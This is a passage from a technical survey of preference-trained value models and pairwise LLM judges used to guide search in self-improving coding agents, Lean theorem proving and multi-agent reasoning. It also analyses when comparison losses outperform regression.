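where r_b is the agent's rank by strength, r_a its rank by accuracy on the 50 tasks, and v the number of times it has already been a parent. The best rank is 0. An unused agent that ranks first with the judge and third by accuracy has a weight of e⁻², or 0.135. The most accurate agent, if it ranks second with the judge and has been a parent three times, has a weight of e⁻¹/4, or 0.092. When the researchers removed the factor for previous use, the best agent's score on Polyglot, a set of 225 tasks in six programming languages, fell from 35.1% to 30.1%.

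### What the judge saves

Ten comparisons cost about $0.44 and took 0.04 hours of processor time in one configuration, while running 50 tasks cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours. The judge usually finishes all its comparisons before the new agent completes its first task.

The search still evaluates agents, but the judge decides which to evaluate first and lets the search build on an agent while its results are pending. Over five runs, most of the time saved came from creating and evaluating agents in parallel, and expanding agents early based on the judge's ranking saved less. One full search with a 30-billion-parameter coding model cost $34.30, including $4.10 for the judge. It used 224 processor hours and found an agent that solved 31.1% of Polyglot. An earlier parallel search without a judge reached 30.5% in 347 hours.

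### Searches with and without the judge

Fu and colleagues ran one search with the judge and one without on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Both searches started from an agent that solved 40.0% of the tasks. They then evaluated the two highest-ranked agents from each search three more times.

| Search | Agent | Score during search | Three repeats | Mean of all four | Standard deviation |
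|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With judge | Judge's first choice | 53.3% | 46.7%, 48.3%, 53.3% | 50.4% | 3.0 |
| With judge | Judge's second choice | 55.0% | 48.3%, 56.7%, 55.0% | 53.8% | 3.2 |
| Without judge | Most accurate | 51.7% | 38.3%, 45.0%, 43.3% | 44.6% | 4.8 |
| Without judge | Second most accurate (tied) | 48.3% | 50.0%, 51.7%, 51.7% | 50.4% | 1.4 |

The agents from the search with the judge averaged 52.1% and the others 47.5%, a difference of fewer than three tasks. Much of the gap comes from one agent that scored 51.7% during the search but averaged only 42.2% afterwards. This is a common risk when agents are chosen by a noisy test, because the top score is often partly luck. Each kind of search was run only once, so the standard deviations show how much one agent's score varies but not how much the result would change if the whole search ran again.

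The results on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, suggest that the judge helps most with the final choice of agent. The starting agent averaged 29.2% over three evaluations. In the search with the judge, the agent the judge preferred averaged 36.7%, while the agent that had scored highest during the search averaged 28.1%. The judge had identified from the latter's code that a new checking tool was off by default, and that the rewritten command tool started afresh at every call although it was described as keeping state between calls. SIFT's standard procedure returns the agent that scored highest during the search, which was the wrong choice here. In the search without a judge, the highest-scoring agent averaged 29.2%, the same as the starting agent. It is the only agent from that search with repeated results, so the search may have produced a better one.

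On Polyglot, with o3-mini as the coding model, the search reached 29.8% without a judge and 35.1% with one. Three more searches with the judge reached between 32.0% and 35.6%, so all four beat the single search without it. The judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than o3-mini. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as judge, the search reached 31.6%. Part of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model's knowledge of programming. The researchers did not test whether the same judge would help as much if it gave each agent a score instead.

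### One strength per node or a model for unseen nodes

Each fitted strength belongs to one node. The fit uses only wins and losses, so results for one agent don't carry over to another with similar code. A new agent has no informative strength until the judge has compared it with others, whereas a trained value model such as rStar-Math's can score a new node immediately.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* why a reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than a ranking needs. Estimating a separate strength for each of N items from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Their example is a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model often trains on only N/2 comparisons of N texts, each used once, which is far too few to estimate separate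 strengths. The network can still learn because it predicts each score from features of the text, so one comparison also affects the scores of similar texts. They prove that the predicted preferences approach the true ones as the number of pairs grows, provided the true scores vary smoothly enough with those features.

LLaMA-Berry combines the two approaches. Its reward model generalises to new problems but outputs comparisons, so the program has to build a new ranking for each problem. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, which is manageable with a small model and short texts. SIFT compares only some of the pairs. If all 30 new agents in a search pass the first check, the judge makes at most 255 comparisons, instead of the 465 needed to compare every pair among the 31 agents. A value model would need one evaluation per node.

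Choosing pairs carefully can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. SIFT compares each new agent with the current leaders, which gives more information about the top of the ranking than the bottom. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a search that also rewrites complete solutions, goes further. It estimates an uncertainty for each Bradley-Terry strength and uses a dueling-bandit method to concentrate comparisons on solutions that could still be the best. One 4-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the solutions. On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten rounds and eventually reached 94%. Best-of-n with the same kind of comparisons scored at least 20 percentage points lower, so most of the improvement came from the repeated rewriting.

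### Cycles and biased judges

According to *ELSPR* (2025), even strong language-model judges such as GPT-4 often give intransitive verdicts, and earlier attempts to reduce these cycles with six different prompts had limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces the cycles to weaknesses in the judge's reasoning and to position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths made the rankings more reliable.

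A single strength can also hide a trade-off. Fu and colleagues give the example of a change that improves long debugging tasks but makes simple syntax repairs worse. A judge that weighs these skills differently from pair to pair could produce a cycle without misjudging any pair. However, SIFT ultimately measures agents by the share of tasks they solve, which puts them in a single order.

Position bias is the easiest bias to correct, because the judge can compare each pair in both orders. Karlekar and colleagues do this and discard the pair if the verdicts disagree. In SIFT, judging both orders made little difference. When the judge saw only the changes to each agent's code, it raised the rank correlation between strength and measured accuracy from 0.40 to 0.43. Showing the judge the complete files raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.68, and judging both orders then gave 0.67 at almost twice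 the cost.

A judge can also be less reliable among the top agents than over the whole ranking. On TerminalBench, GPT-5 and the stronger GPT-5.4 had almost the same rank correlation with measured performance over 20 agents, at 0.71 and 0.72. But among the five agents that each judge ranked highest, GPT-5 ordered only half the pairs correctly, while GPT-5.4 ordered all of them correctly. A cheaper judge may therefore be good enough to guide the search but not to choose the final agent.

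Extra comparisons reduce random errors but can't correct a preference that the judge applies every time. Fu and colleagues found that their judge favoured conservative changes. In the SWE-bench search, it ranked an agent with a cautious change first because the other agent might put an edit in the wrong place without warning. The other agent averaged 3.4 points higher, although this is close to the variation between evaluations. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies such biases, for example a preference for confident answers over correct ones, because it relies only on the model's own verdicts. SIFT limits the damage by also using measured accuracy to choose parents. LLaMA-Berry has no such check during the search, so a wrong solution in a style that the reward model favours could win every comparison without creating a cycle.

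## Formal proofs: ranking failed attempts for repair

LLaMA-Berry needs a reward model to judge whether a rewritten solution is correct. In formal mathematics, the compiler for the proof language Lean can do this exactly, by checking every step and either accepting the proof or listing its errors. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, use these errors to repair failed proofs. The root of their search tree is the theorem, and every other node is a complete but failed proof with its error messages. The compiler doesn't show which failed proof is worth repairing, so they trained a value model on comparisons to choose.

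### Repairing a proof or starting again

Each expansion produces one new proof. If the search expands the root, the prover (the language model that acts as the policy) writes a proof from scratch. If it expands a failed proof, the prover reads that proof, with each error message inserted at the line where it arose, and writes a corrected version. The prompt leaves out all earlier attempts, so it stays about the same length no matter how many repairs came before.

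One theorem in the paper states that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. The prover tried induction on n + 1, and the compiler reported an unsolved goal in the base case. With this message in its prompt, the prover rebuilt the argument as an induction on n, and Lean accepted it.

The baseline is random tree search, which picks every node with equal probability. At the k-th attempt the tree has k nodes, one of which is the root, so the expected number of fresh starts in n attempts is

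1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

or about 5 in 64 attempts and 6 in 256. Random search therefore spends nearly all its budget on repairs, which pays only if a repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh start. If each fresh start has a 1% chance, 64 of them solve a problem 47% of the time. By the paper's formula, random tree search solves it 71% of the time if each repair has a 2% chance, but only 29% of the time if each has a 0.5% chance.

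### How the labels teach the model to start again

Li, Tian and Wang make preference pairs by two rules:

1. On a path that ends in an accepted proof, each later node beats each earlier one, including the root.
2. The root beats every failed proof that is not on a successful path.

Ahn and colleagues' robot planner also prefers histories closer to the goal, but it has no counterpart to the second rule. Suppose a search on the divisibility theorem produces this tree:

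- R: the theorem
  - A: induction on n + 1, with the starting case unsolved
    - A1: a different command in the same place, with the same error
    - A2: induction on n, with one arithmetic step unproved
      - A3: the arithmetic step repaired, and the proof accepted
  - B: an automatic arithmetic command applied to the whole theorem, which fails
    - B1: the same command after some rearranging, which also fails

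The successful path is R, A, A2, A3. The first rule gives six pairs, which rank A3 above A2, A2 above A, and A above the root, R. With these pairs alone, the root would lose every comparison, and the model would learn that repairing any failed proof is better than starting again. The second rule adds three pairs, which rank R above A1, B and B1. The root's score then serves as a threshold, and only failed proofs that score above it are worth repairing.

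The paper doesn't state its loss, but it follows the standard method of learning from preferences, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss. If one in five failed proofs of a certain kind lies on a successful path, proofs of that kind beat the root in a fifth of their comparisons with it. The loss on those comparisons is smallest when they score ln 4, or about 1.39, below the root. Comparisons with the root therefore give much the same information as pointwise labels of success or failure.

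### From scores to the next attempt

The search picks each node with probability proportional to exp(V), where V is its score. This is a softmax over all the nodes in the tree, and how strongly it favours the best node depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the root scores 0 and two failed proofs score −2 and −1.5. The search picks the root, and so starts a new proof, with probability 1/(1 + 0.14 + 0.22), or 74%, compared with 33% if it chose uniformly at random. If a repair then produces a failed proof with a score of 1, the search picks that proof 67% of the time and the root 25%. Every node keeps some chance of selection, so the search may still repair a low-scoring proof later.

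Training alternates with search. The first value model learns from trees built by random search, and each later model also learns from trees built in searches guided by the previous model. The paper doesn't report the number of rounds or preference pairs.

The value model starts as a copy of the repair-trained prover, which has 8 or 32 billion parameters. An extra output layer turns the network's representation of the last token into a score, and training adjusts the whole network. The second model takes extra memory, but scoring accounts for less than 0.1% of the running time because it needs only one pass over the text. In contrast, the 32-billion-parameter prover generates about 3,600 tokens per attempt on average on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

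### Value guidance against random search

Li, Tian and Wang built the system on two existing provers, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The table gives the number of problems solved with the same number of attempts. ProofNet contains university textbook problems, and MathOlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

| Test | Problems | Attempts | 8B, random | 8B, value-guided | 32B, random | 32B, value-guided |
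|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 64 | 198 | 200 | 206 | 212 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 64 | 58 | 57 | 88 | 90 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 360 | 64 | 31 | 31 | 109 | 124 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 64 | 17 | 20 | 63 | 63 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 128 | 20 | 23 | 80 | 82 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 256 | 21 | 25 | 104 | 110 |

Across the four tests, with 64 attempts, value guidance helped the 8B prover solve 4 more of the 1,635 problems and the 32B prover solve 23 more. Fifteen of those 23 came from MathOlympiadBench. The 32B prover gained nothing on PutnamBench until it had more than 64 attempts. The 8B prover gained nothing on MathOlympiadBench and solved one fewer problem on ProofNet. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences of two or three problems could easily be due to chance.

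On miniF2F, the 32B prover gained mostly on the harder problems. The original prover had failed on 38 problems in 64 attempts. Of these, the trained prover solved 4 with fresh starts only, 5 with repairs only, 7 with random search and 10 with value guidance.

A 1971 Putnam problem illustrates the choice between repairing a failed proof and starting over. Random search needed 45 nodes to find a proof, while value-guided search needed 5. The value model scored the root above the failed proofs directly below it, so the guided search mostly made fresh attempts. But this is a single chosen example, and the average benefit is much smaller.

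### The larger gain from repair

Most of the improvement came from repairing proofs at all and from training the prover to do it. In the first of two training stages, the researchers paired the prover's failed and correct proofs of the same theorem and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an explanation of how to get from the failed proof to the correct one. In the second, called expert iteration, the prover repaired its own failures on training problems and learned from the successful repairs. The 32B prover trained on about 22,400 examples, half of them repairs and half proofs written from scratch.

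The next table adds these changes one at a time, with the 32B prover and 64 attempts.

| Prover and search | PutnamBench | MathOlympiadBench | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover, fresh starts only | 32 | 53 | 58 |
| Original prover, random tree search | 46 | 92 | 98 |
| After the first training stage | 47 | 94 | 98 |
| After expert iteration | 63 | 109 | 88 |
| With value guidance | 63 | 124 | 90 |

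On PutnamBench, repair without new training added 14 solved problems, the two training stages added 17, and value guidance added none. On MathOlympiadBench, value guidance added as many as expert iteration. On ProofNet, the prover solved ten fewer problems after expert iteration.

With 256 attempts on PutnamBench, the original prover solved 41 problems and the repair-trained prover solved 104 with random search. Value guidance raised the total to 110. A version trained on 43,000 proofs written from scratch solved only 44, so extra training data doesn't explain the gain from repair. Extra text doesn't explain it either, since the repair-trained prover generated about half as many tokens as the original because its attempts were much shorter. The result of 110 was the best for a prover of about this size, although systems with far larger budgets had solved more than 600 problems.

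A prover without suitable training may gain nothing from repair. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Jack Li and Sophia Li (2026) gave two models four attempts at each of a set of hard miniF2F problems. When each attempt started fresh, Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 34 of 137. When each prompt included a failed proof and its errors, Qwen solved 40 and DeepSeek-Prover solved 12. When DeepSeek-Prover was shown one of its own failed proofs without the errors, it copied the proof in 61% of its answers. Goedel-Prover-V2 probably gained from repair straight away because its developers had already trained it to correct its own mistakes.

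### What the labels and the comparison leave out

A failed proof's position on a successful path is only a proxy for how promising it is. A repair can introduce new errors before a later repair succeeds, and the first rule still ranks the damaged version above the better one before it. But the assumption that later versions build on earlier ones is usually sound. Li, Tian and Wang inspected 200 repairs from each of their four training sets and found that between 93% and 99% kept much of the previous proof.

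The second rule is less reliable because it treats a proof that nobody tried to repair as a dead end. In the small tree, the search never expanded A1 or B1, but the rule ranks both below the root. On average, about half the nodes in a random tree are never expanded. A few failed repairs are also weak evidence that a proof is a dead end. If each repair has a 2% chance of success, three repairs all fail 94% of the time.

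The root gets credit for a success anywhere in the tree, because every successful path begins there, whereas a failed proof gets credit only for successes among the repairs that follow from it. The labels therefore favour fresh starts, which may help simply because random search makes so few of them. Restarting at a fixed rate, such as one attempt in four, would test this, but the paper compares value guidance only with random search and with searches that always restart or always repair.

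Other Lean systems use fixed rules. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) allows a set number of repairs for each rejected proof step before abandoning it. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps improving the best proof so far, uses a language model to compare proofs in pairs, and samples new proofs when progress stalls.

The paper also has no value model trained by regression on the same trees, so its results can't show whether comparisons were the better choice of label. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, tested both kinds of label on repairs to faulty Python programs. They trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter model with each loss and measured the average number of repairs until the first fix. The average was 13.6 with regression on the number of repairs still needed, 13.3 with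 pairs of siblings, and 12.2 with pairs from across the tree. Predicting a probability for each possible number of repairs did best, at 11.8, though its lead over pairs from across the tree was within the noise. Their training trees contained every proposed repair up to a depth of four, so no unexplored branch above that depth could be mislabelled as a dead end.

### Value models for single proof steps

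Most value models in formal proving score partial proofs rather than complete proofs that failed. In these systems, a node is the list of goals still to prove, and each branch is a tactic, a command that changes those goals. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately, so the partial proof at every node is valid so far, although it may not lead to a complete proof.

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained such a model on 454,000 preference pairs. In some pairs, the preferred state is the later of two on a successful path, as in the first rule in *Compile to Compress*. In the others, a state on the path is preferred to a sibling that did not lead to a proof. The model ordered 78% of test pairs correctly. With 256 searches per problem, the prover solved 59.4% of miniF2F when it ranked states by the probability it had assigned to its own tactics, and 65.9% when the value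 model guided half the searches. Part of this gain may come from mixing two kinds of search, which find different proofs.

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *HunyuanProver*, trained a value model to predict the number of steps remaining in a proof, first as a broad range and then more exactly. This raised accuracy on miniF2F from 64.8% to 68.4%, again compared with ranking by the prover's own probabilities. *LeanProgress* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the same number.

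A recent example is the Lean system *REAP*, which is unrelated to the robot planner of the same name. Its 1.7-billion-parameter prover, Reaper-1, has a value head that sorts each state into one of 32 classes by the number of tactics left in a verified proof. If a state splits into several separate goals, the search uses the estimate for the hardest one. With 32 searches per problem, Reaper-1 solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F problems, and 193 when the researchers fixed every value at zero. On the problems that both versions solved, the value head shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5. The researchers ran this test only at their largest budget, 8,192 simulations per search. The full system solved 188 problems with 512 simulations, so better guidance had little room to help at the larger budget.

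Reaper-1 also shows how distance can become a poor measure of remaining work. Each tactic counts as one step however much it does, and the prover learned to do more with each tactic during training. On problems it could solve throughout training, the average proof fell from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median time to run a tactic rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) trains its value model on a similar target, the depth of the remaining proof, but first splits complex tactics in human-written proofs into simpler ones. Its prover solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 searches per problem, but Kripner and Straka did not test it without the value model.

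## Regression and comparison losses on the same data

Many of the experiments so far changed the training examples, the policy or the search along with the loss. A cleaner test would train one model to predict a set of numerical labels and another on comparisons made from those labels, and keep everything else the same. The experiments that came closest to this gave conflicting results. Soft labels beat pairs when Luo and colleagues tested how well models classified steps, but pairs beat regression in rStar-Math's tree search.

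### Game scores and robot rewards

In an early experiment of this kind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*) trained reinforcement learning agents that never observed the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward.

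To test the loss, the researchers replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward. In one version, the program indicated which of two clips had earned more reward. In the other, it gave a clip's total reward, and the model learned to predict that total by minimising mean squared error.

On seven Atari video games, with 5,500 labels and three runs per game, regression and comparisons performed differently on individual games, but neither was consistently better. On simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs per task, comparisons worked much better. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the wide variation in the size of rewards in the robot tasks. Squared error gives the most weight to large rewards. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 adds 100 to the total squared error, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 1 adds only 1. In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards,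 so the model effectively predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. They could not do this in the robot tasks because the relative sizes of the rewards matter there.

The Atari result is more relevant to search in mathematics, where success rates always lie between 0 and 1, and the robot result is more relevant to planning, where remaining costs can vary widely. In both experiments, the agents kept supplying new clips as they learned, so the two reward models did not train on exactly the same data. The researchers also normalized the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, which removed any advantage regression might have had in learning the general level of reward.

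### Two losses on one set of search trees

*MASPRM*, from October 2025, tests the two losses in a tree search. Its value model guides a team of language-model agents that take turns working on a problem. For school word problems, a reader restates the question, a planner proposes an approach, a solver carries it out and a verifier gives the final answer. Each agent acts once, so a solution has four steps. Sibling steps are alternative messages from the same agent.

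The training data came from a Monte Carlo tree search with 40 simulations per problem and up to three candidate messages at each node. As in rStar-Math, each message's Q-value was its average result on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers turned the same trees into two training sets:

- For comparisons, the program removed duplicate messages at each node and paired the best siblings with the worst, up to the limit of eight pairs per tree.
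- For regression, it took the complete transcripts in each tree and labelled every step with its Q-value.

They then trained the same network with either the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs or mean squared error on the Q-values. The table shows accuracy when each model guided a search with ten simulations per problem. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and LogiQA contains logic questions. The first row shows the accuracy of a search guided by the probabilities that the agents assigned to their own messages.

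| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own probabilities | 62.5% | 42.5% | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| 1.5B model, regression | 65.5% | 44.1% | 67.6% | 41.9% |
| 1.5B model, comparisons | 69.8% | 47.3% | 68.8% | 42.2% |
| 7B model, regression | 73.3% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 44.4% |
| 7B model, comparisons | 82.9% | 51.8% | 75.2% | 45.5% |

The comparison loss gave higher accuracy than the regression loss in all eight cases. The largest gain, 9.6 points on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter model, is about 127 of the 1,319 test problems and far too large to be chance variation in the search. On the other three tests, the larger model gained between 0.3 and 1.2 points, about as much as its accuracy varied between repeated searches. On those tests, either loss gave nearly all of the improvement over using the agents' own probabilities.

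Both losses used the same trees but different training examples. The pairs came from the extremes at each node, while regression also used the steps in between. With 40 simulations, the three candidates for the first step average about 13 visits each. But a tree can have up to 81 different final steps, so most of their Q-values are based on one outcome or none. The regression model had to fit many such values, while the limit of eight pairs kept the comparison set small. As in rStar-Math's ablation, the choice of examples could therefore explain part of the gain.

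### Fitting values and fitting differences

Lee and colleagues explain mathematically why either loss can outperform the other. They study a simpler problem than tree search, in which a program makes a single choice. A context x is the situation in which it chooses, such as a mathematics problem with the reasoning written so far, and an action a is one of the options, such as a next step. The training data consist of independently drawn contexts, several actions sampled for each context, and a noisy numerical reward y for each action.

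They compare two ways to train a score f(x, a) on these rewards. Value regression is ordinary pointwise training, which minimises the average of

(f(x, a) − y)²

Value difference regression takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, from the same context and fits the difference between their rewards. It minimises the average of

[(f(x, a₁) − f(x, a₂)) − (y₁ − y₂)]²

In the algebra example, steps A and B have labels of 0.75 and 0.375. A model that predicts 0.95 and 0.575 is too high by 0.2 on both. Its value regression loss is 0.04, but its difference loss is zero because the predicted gap of 0.375 equals the gap between the labels. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Unlike that loss, it requires numerical labels and has its minimum at a finite gap even on a single pair.

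The evaluation metric for a trained model is its regret. In each new context, the program chooses the action with the highest score, and regret is the average difference between the best action's true reward and the chosen action's.

### Why a context-only term cancels

The theory assumes that the true average reward has two parts:

r(x, a) = v(x, a) + b(x)

The first part, v, depends on the action and may also depend on the context, while the second part, b, depends only on the context. For example, a problem's difficulty could act as b, lowering the success rate of every possible next step. Lee and colleagues assume that the model can represent v exactly, but they don't assume this about b.

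Subtracting the rewards of two actions in the same context gives

r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) = v(x, a₁) + b(x) − v(x, a₂) − b(x) = v(x, a₁) − v(x, a₂)

The context term b cancels in the difference, whatever its size or form, and has no effect on which action is best. Difference regression therefore does not have to fit b, while value regression has to fit it or absorb it into other parts of the score.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which absorbing it reverses the ranking. In algebra terms, suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Cross-multiplying raises the chance of success by 0.125 on both, but the policy mostly tries whole numbers on easy problems and mostly cross-multiplies on hard ones.

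| Problems | Share of samples that cross-multiply | Success after cross-multiplying | Success after trying numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 75% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average over samples | 50% | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

Trying numbers has the higher average only because the policy does it mostly on easy problems. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose training can choose between only two functions, both of which ignore difficulty. The first scores cross-multiplying 0.125 and trying numbers 0, which is the correct difference between them. The second gives the averages in the last row. Value regression selects the second, whose mean squared error is 0.105, compared with 0.281 for the first. The program then tries numbers on every problem and loses 0.125 each time. More data only makes this choice more certain. Difference regression selects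 the first function, which fits every pair of siblings exactly. To do so, it needs only one context in which the policy sampled both actions. If the policy samples two actions in each of 20 contexts, the chance that none includes both actions is less than 1 in 10,000.

Value regression fails here because neither function can use the problem's difficulty. A large language model reads the problem and may learn how hard it is, in which case value regression could fit both parts. The practical question is how much of the variation between problems a value model fails to learn. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their assumption holds for language models.

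Difficulty is also unlikely to lower every success rate by the same amount, since success rates can't fall below zero. Suppose a harder problem cuts the odds of success to a tenth after both steps. The success rates of A and B fall from 0.75 and 0.375 to 0.23 and 0.06, so the gap shrinks from 0.375 to 0.17, but the gap in log odds remains ln 5, or 1.61. A change of this kind cancels exactly in the Bradley-Terry loss on individual rollouts, which is fitted to differences in log odds, but not in a difference between success rates.

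Comparisons remove only the errors that all the actions in a context share, so they don't help if the model can't represent what makes one action better than another. Lee and colleagues prove that, without their assumption, there is a lower bound on expected regret for every training method, even one that can choose any policy. For each sufficiently large but finite dataset, the method's expected regret on some problems is at least an amount that depends on how badly the model fits. These problems may have to change as the dataset grows, so the bound doesn't show that a method would keep failing on one fixed problem with unlimited data.

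### What the error bounds depend on

Lee and colleagues also calculate how quickly each method's error shrinks with more data. Let Nₓ be the number of contexts, Nₐ the number of actions sampled in each, and N = Nₓ · Nₐ the total number of labels. They define error as the mean squared error after subtracting each context's average from both the predictions and the true rewards, so it measures only mistakes about the differences in reward between actions.

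When training chooses from K candidate functions, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out constant factors, at most

Value regression: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N] · ln(K/δ)

Difference regression: [F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N] · ln(K/δ)

Here F is the largest absolute score that any candidate can give, R is the largest possible absolute reward, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves against the true rewards.

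The first term in the bound for value regression, 2ε, doesn't shrink with more data and can be large just because the candidates can't represent the context term. The bound for difference regression has no such term. Its F·R term also shrinks faster. With 200 contexts and eight actions in each, the denominator is 1,600, compared with 200 for value regression. The larger denominator matters most when the context term makes the rewards much larger than the differences between actions.

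Both bounds contain F²/Nₓ, which depends only on the number of contexts. Sampling more actions for the same problems reduces the noise in the comparisons but gives no direct information about new problems.

A small error leads to low regret only if the data cover the actions that the program might choose. The regret is at most 2 · √(C − 1) times the square root of the bound on the error. C is the average of 1/p over contexts, where p is the lowest sampling probability among the actions that at least one candidate function would choose in that context. If p is always 1%, C is 100 and the multiplier is about 20.

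These theorems cover squared differences, not the Bradley-Terry loss. The cancellation carries over when the preference label records which reward is higher, since adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither the label nor the loss. But Lee and colleagues leave open whether the error shrinks at the same rates. They also leave open how the choice of pairs affects the result, so the theory doesn't show whether it is better to use only the best and worst siblings.

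### Why many pairs are not many observations

Eight sibling steps form 28 pairs, and 64 form 2,016. These pairs are not independent, because each label appears in many of them. If the label for one of eight steps is too low by chance, all seven pairs that contain it shift against that step.

The difference loss shows exactly how much the pairs overlap. Let eⱼ be the model's error on action j, meaning its score minus the label, and let ē be the average error in that context. Then

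Σ over pairs (eⱼ − eₖ)² = Nₐ · Σ over actions (eⱼ − ē)²

Training on every pair is therefore equivalent to subtracting the average error in each context and fitting what remains. Once the average is removed from eight errors, any seven determine the eighth, so the 28 pairs contain only seven independent differences. In the proof for linear models, this count appears as the factor Nₐ − 1 in the main noise term's denominator, Nₓ · (Nₐ − 1).

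A fixed budget of 1,600 labels could be divided in several ways:

| Contexts | Actions per context | Sibling pairs | Independent differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 2 | 800 | 800 |
| 200 | 8 | 5,600 | 1,400 |
| 25 | 64 | 50,400 | 1,575 |

Reducing the number of contexts from 200 to 25 produces nine times as many pairs but only 12.5% more independent differences, and it multiplies the F²/Nₓ term by eight. Value regression uses all 1,600 numbers in every row, whereas difference regression discards half of the information in the labels when there are two actions per context.

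The number of pairs in a dataset can therefore greatly overstate how much evidence it contains. Tree-PLV's 100,000 pairs, for example, came from 6,000 problems. The theory also treats contexts as independent, but partial solutions in the same search tree share a problem and often several steps. The number of different problems may then be a better guide to generalisation than the number of nodes.

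Pooling all pairs also weights each node in training by the number of pairs it contributes, so a node with 64 candidates has 72 times the weight of one with eight. Lee and colleagues avoid this by averaging the loss within each context first. *MASPRM* limits each tree to eight pairs, partly because the full set would contain many near-duplicates.

### When regression wins

Value regression can do better than a comparison loss when the model is well specified and the data contain few sibling comparisons that show the difference that matters. A model is well specified if it can represent the true reward, including any context term.

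Lee and colleagues give an example with one context and two actions, 0 and 1. The model's score is θ · (1 + a), where a is the action and θ is the only learned parameter, so action 1 always scores twice as much as action 0. Value regression can learn θ from action 0 alone, but difference regression needs both actions. If the policy takes action 1 only 1% of the time and the program samples eight actions per context, only about 8% of contexts contain both. The other 92% contribute only noise to difference regression.

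The bounds for linear models, which score an action by a weighted sum of its features, reflect this trade-off. Any context term that the features can't represent adds error to value regression but not to difference regression. Without such a term, the main part of value regression's bound is never larger than that of difference regression. The smaller parts depend on how evenly the data cover the features or, for difference regression, on how evenly the differences between siblings cover them, which can be much better or much worse.

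An experiment with artificial data varied the two conditions separately. Each context was a point with five coordinates, and the eight actions were the corners of a cube. An action's true value depended on which of two opposite faces of the cube it lay on, and the better face varied with the context. The sampling policy favoured one face in each context and chose from the other with a fixed probability. The researchers also added a context term, whose size they varied relative to a typical action value of 1. Both methods were linear and learned from 200 contexts with eight actions in each.

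The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a negative number means value regression did better. Each column is for one probability of sampling the rarer face. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 0.84.

| Size of context term | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0013 | −0.0007 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |
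| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0036 | +0.0033 | +0.0019 | 0.0000 |
| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0189 | +0.0157 | +0.0090 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0737 | +0.0592 | +0.0340 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.2298 | +0.1978 | +0.1250 | +0.0045 |

With a sampling probability of 0.02, only about 30 of the 200 contexts contain actions from both faces. Without a context term, value regression outperformed difference regression in all eight versions of the problem that the researchers generated. The methods perform about equally when the context term has a size of 0.25, and difference regression is clearly better at larger sizes.

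Value regression's lead of 0.0040 is about half a percent of the regret from random choice, while difference regression's largest lead, 0.2485, is about 30%. Difference regression fails badly only when the policy never samples the rarer face. It then does no better than chance, because the data contain no comparison between the two faces. In the last column, the policy samples both faces equally often in every context, so the context term no longer favours either face and does little harm to value regression. As in the example with easy and hard problems, the harm depends on a link between the context and the actions that the policy samples.

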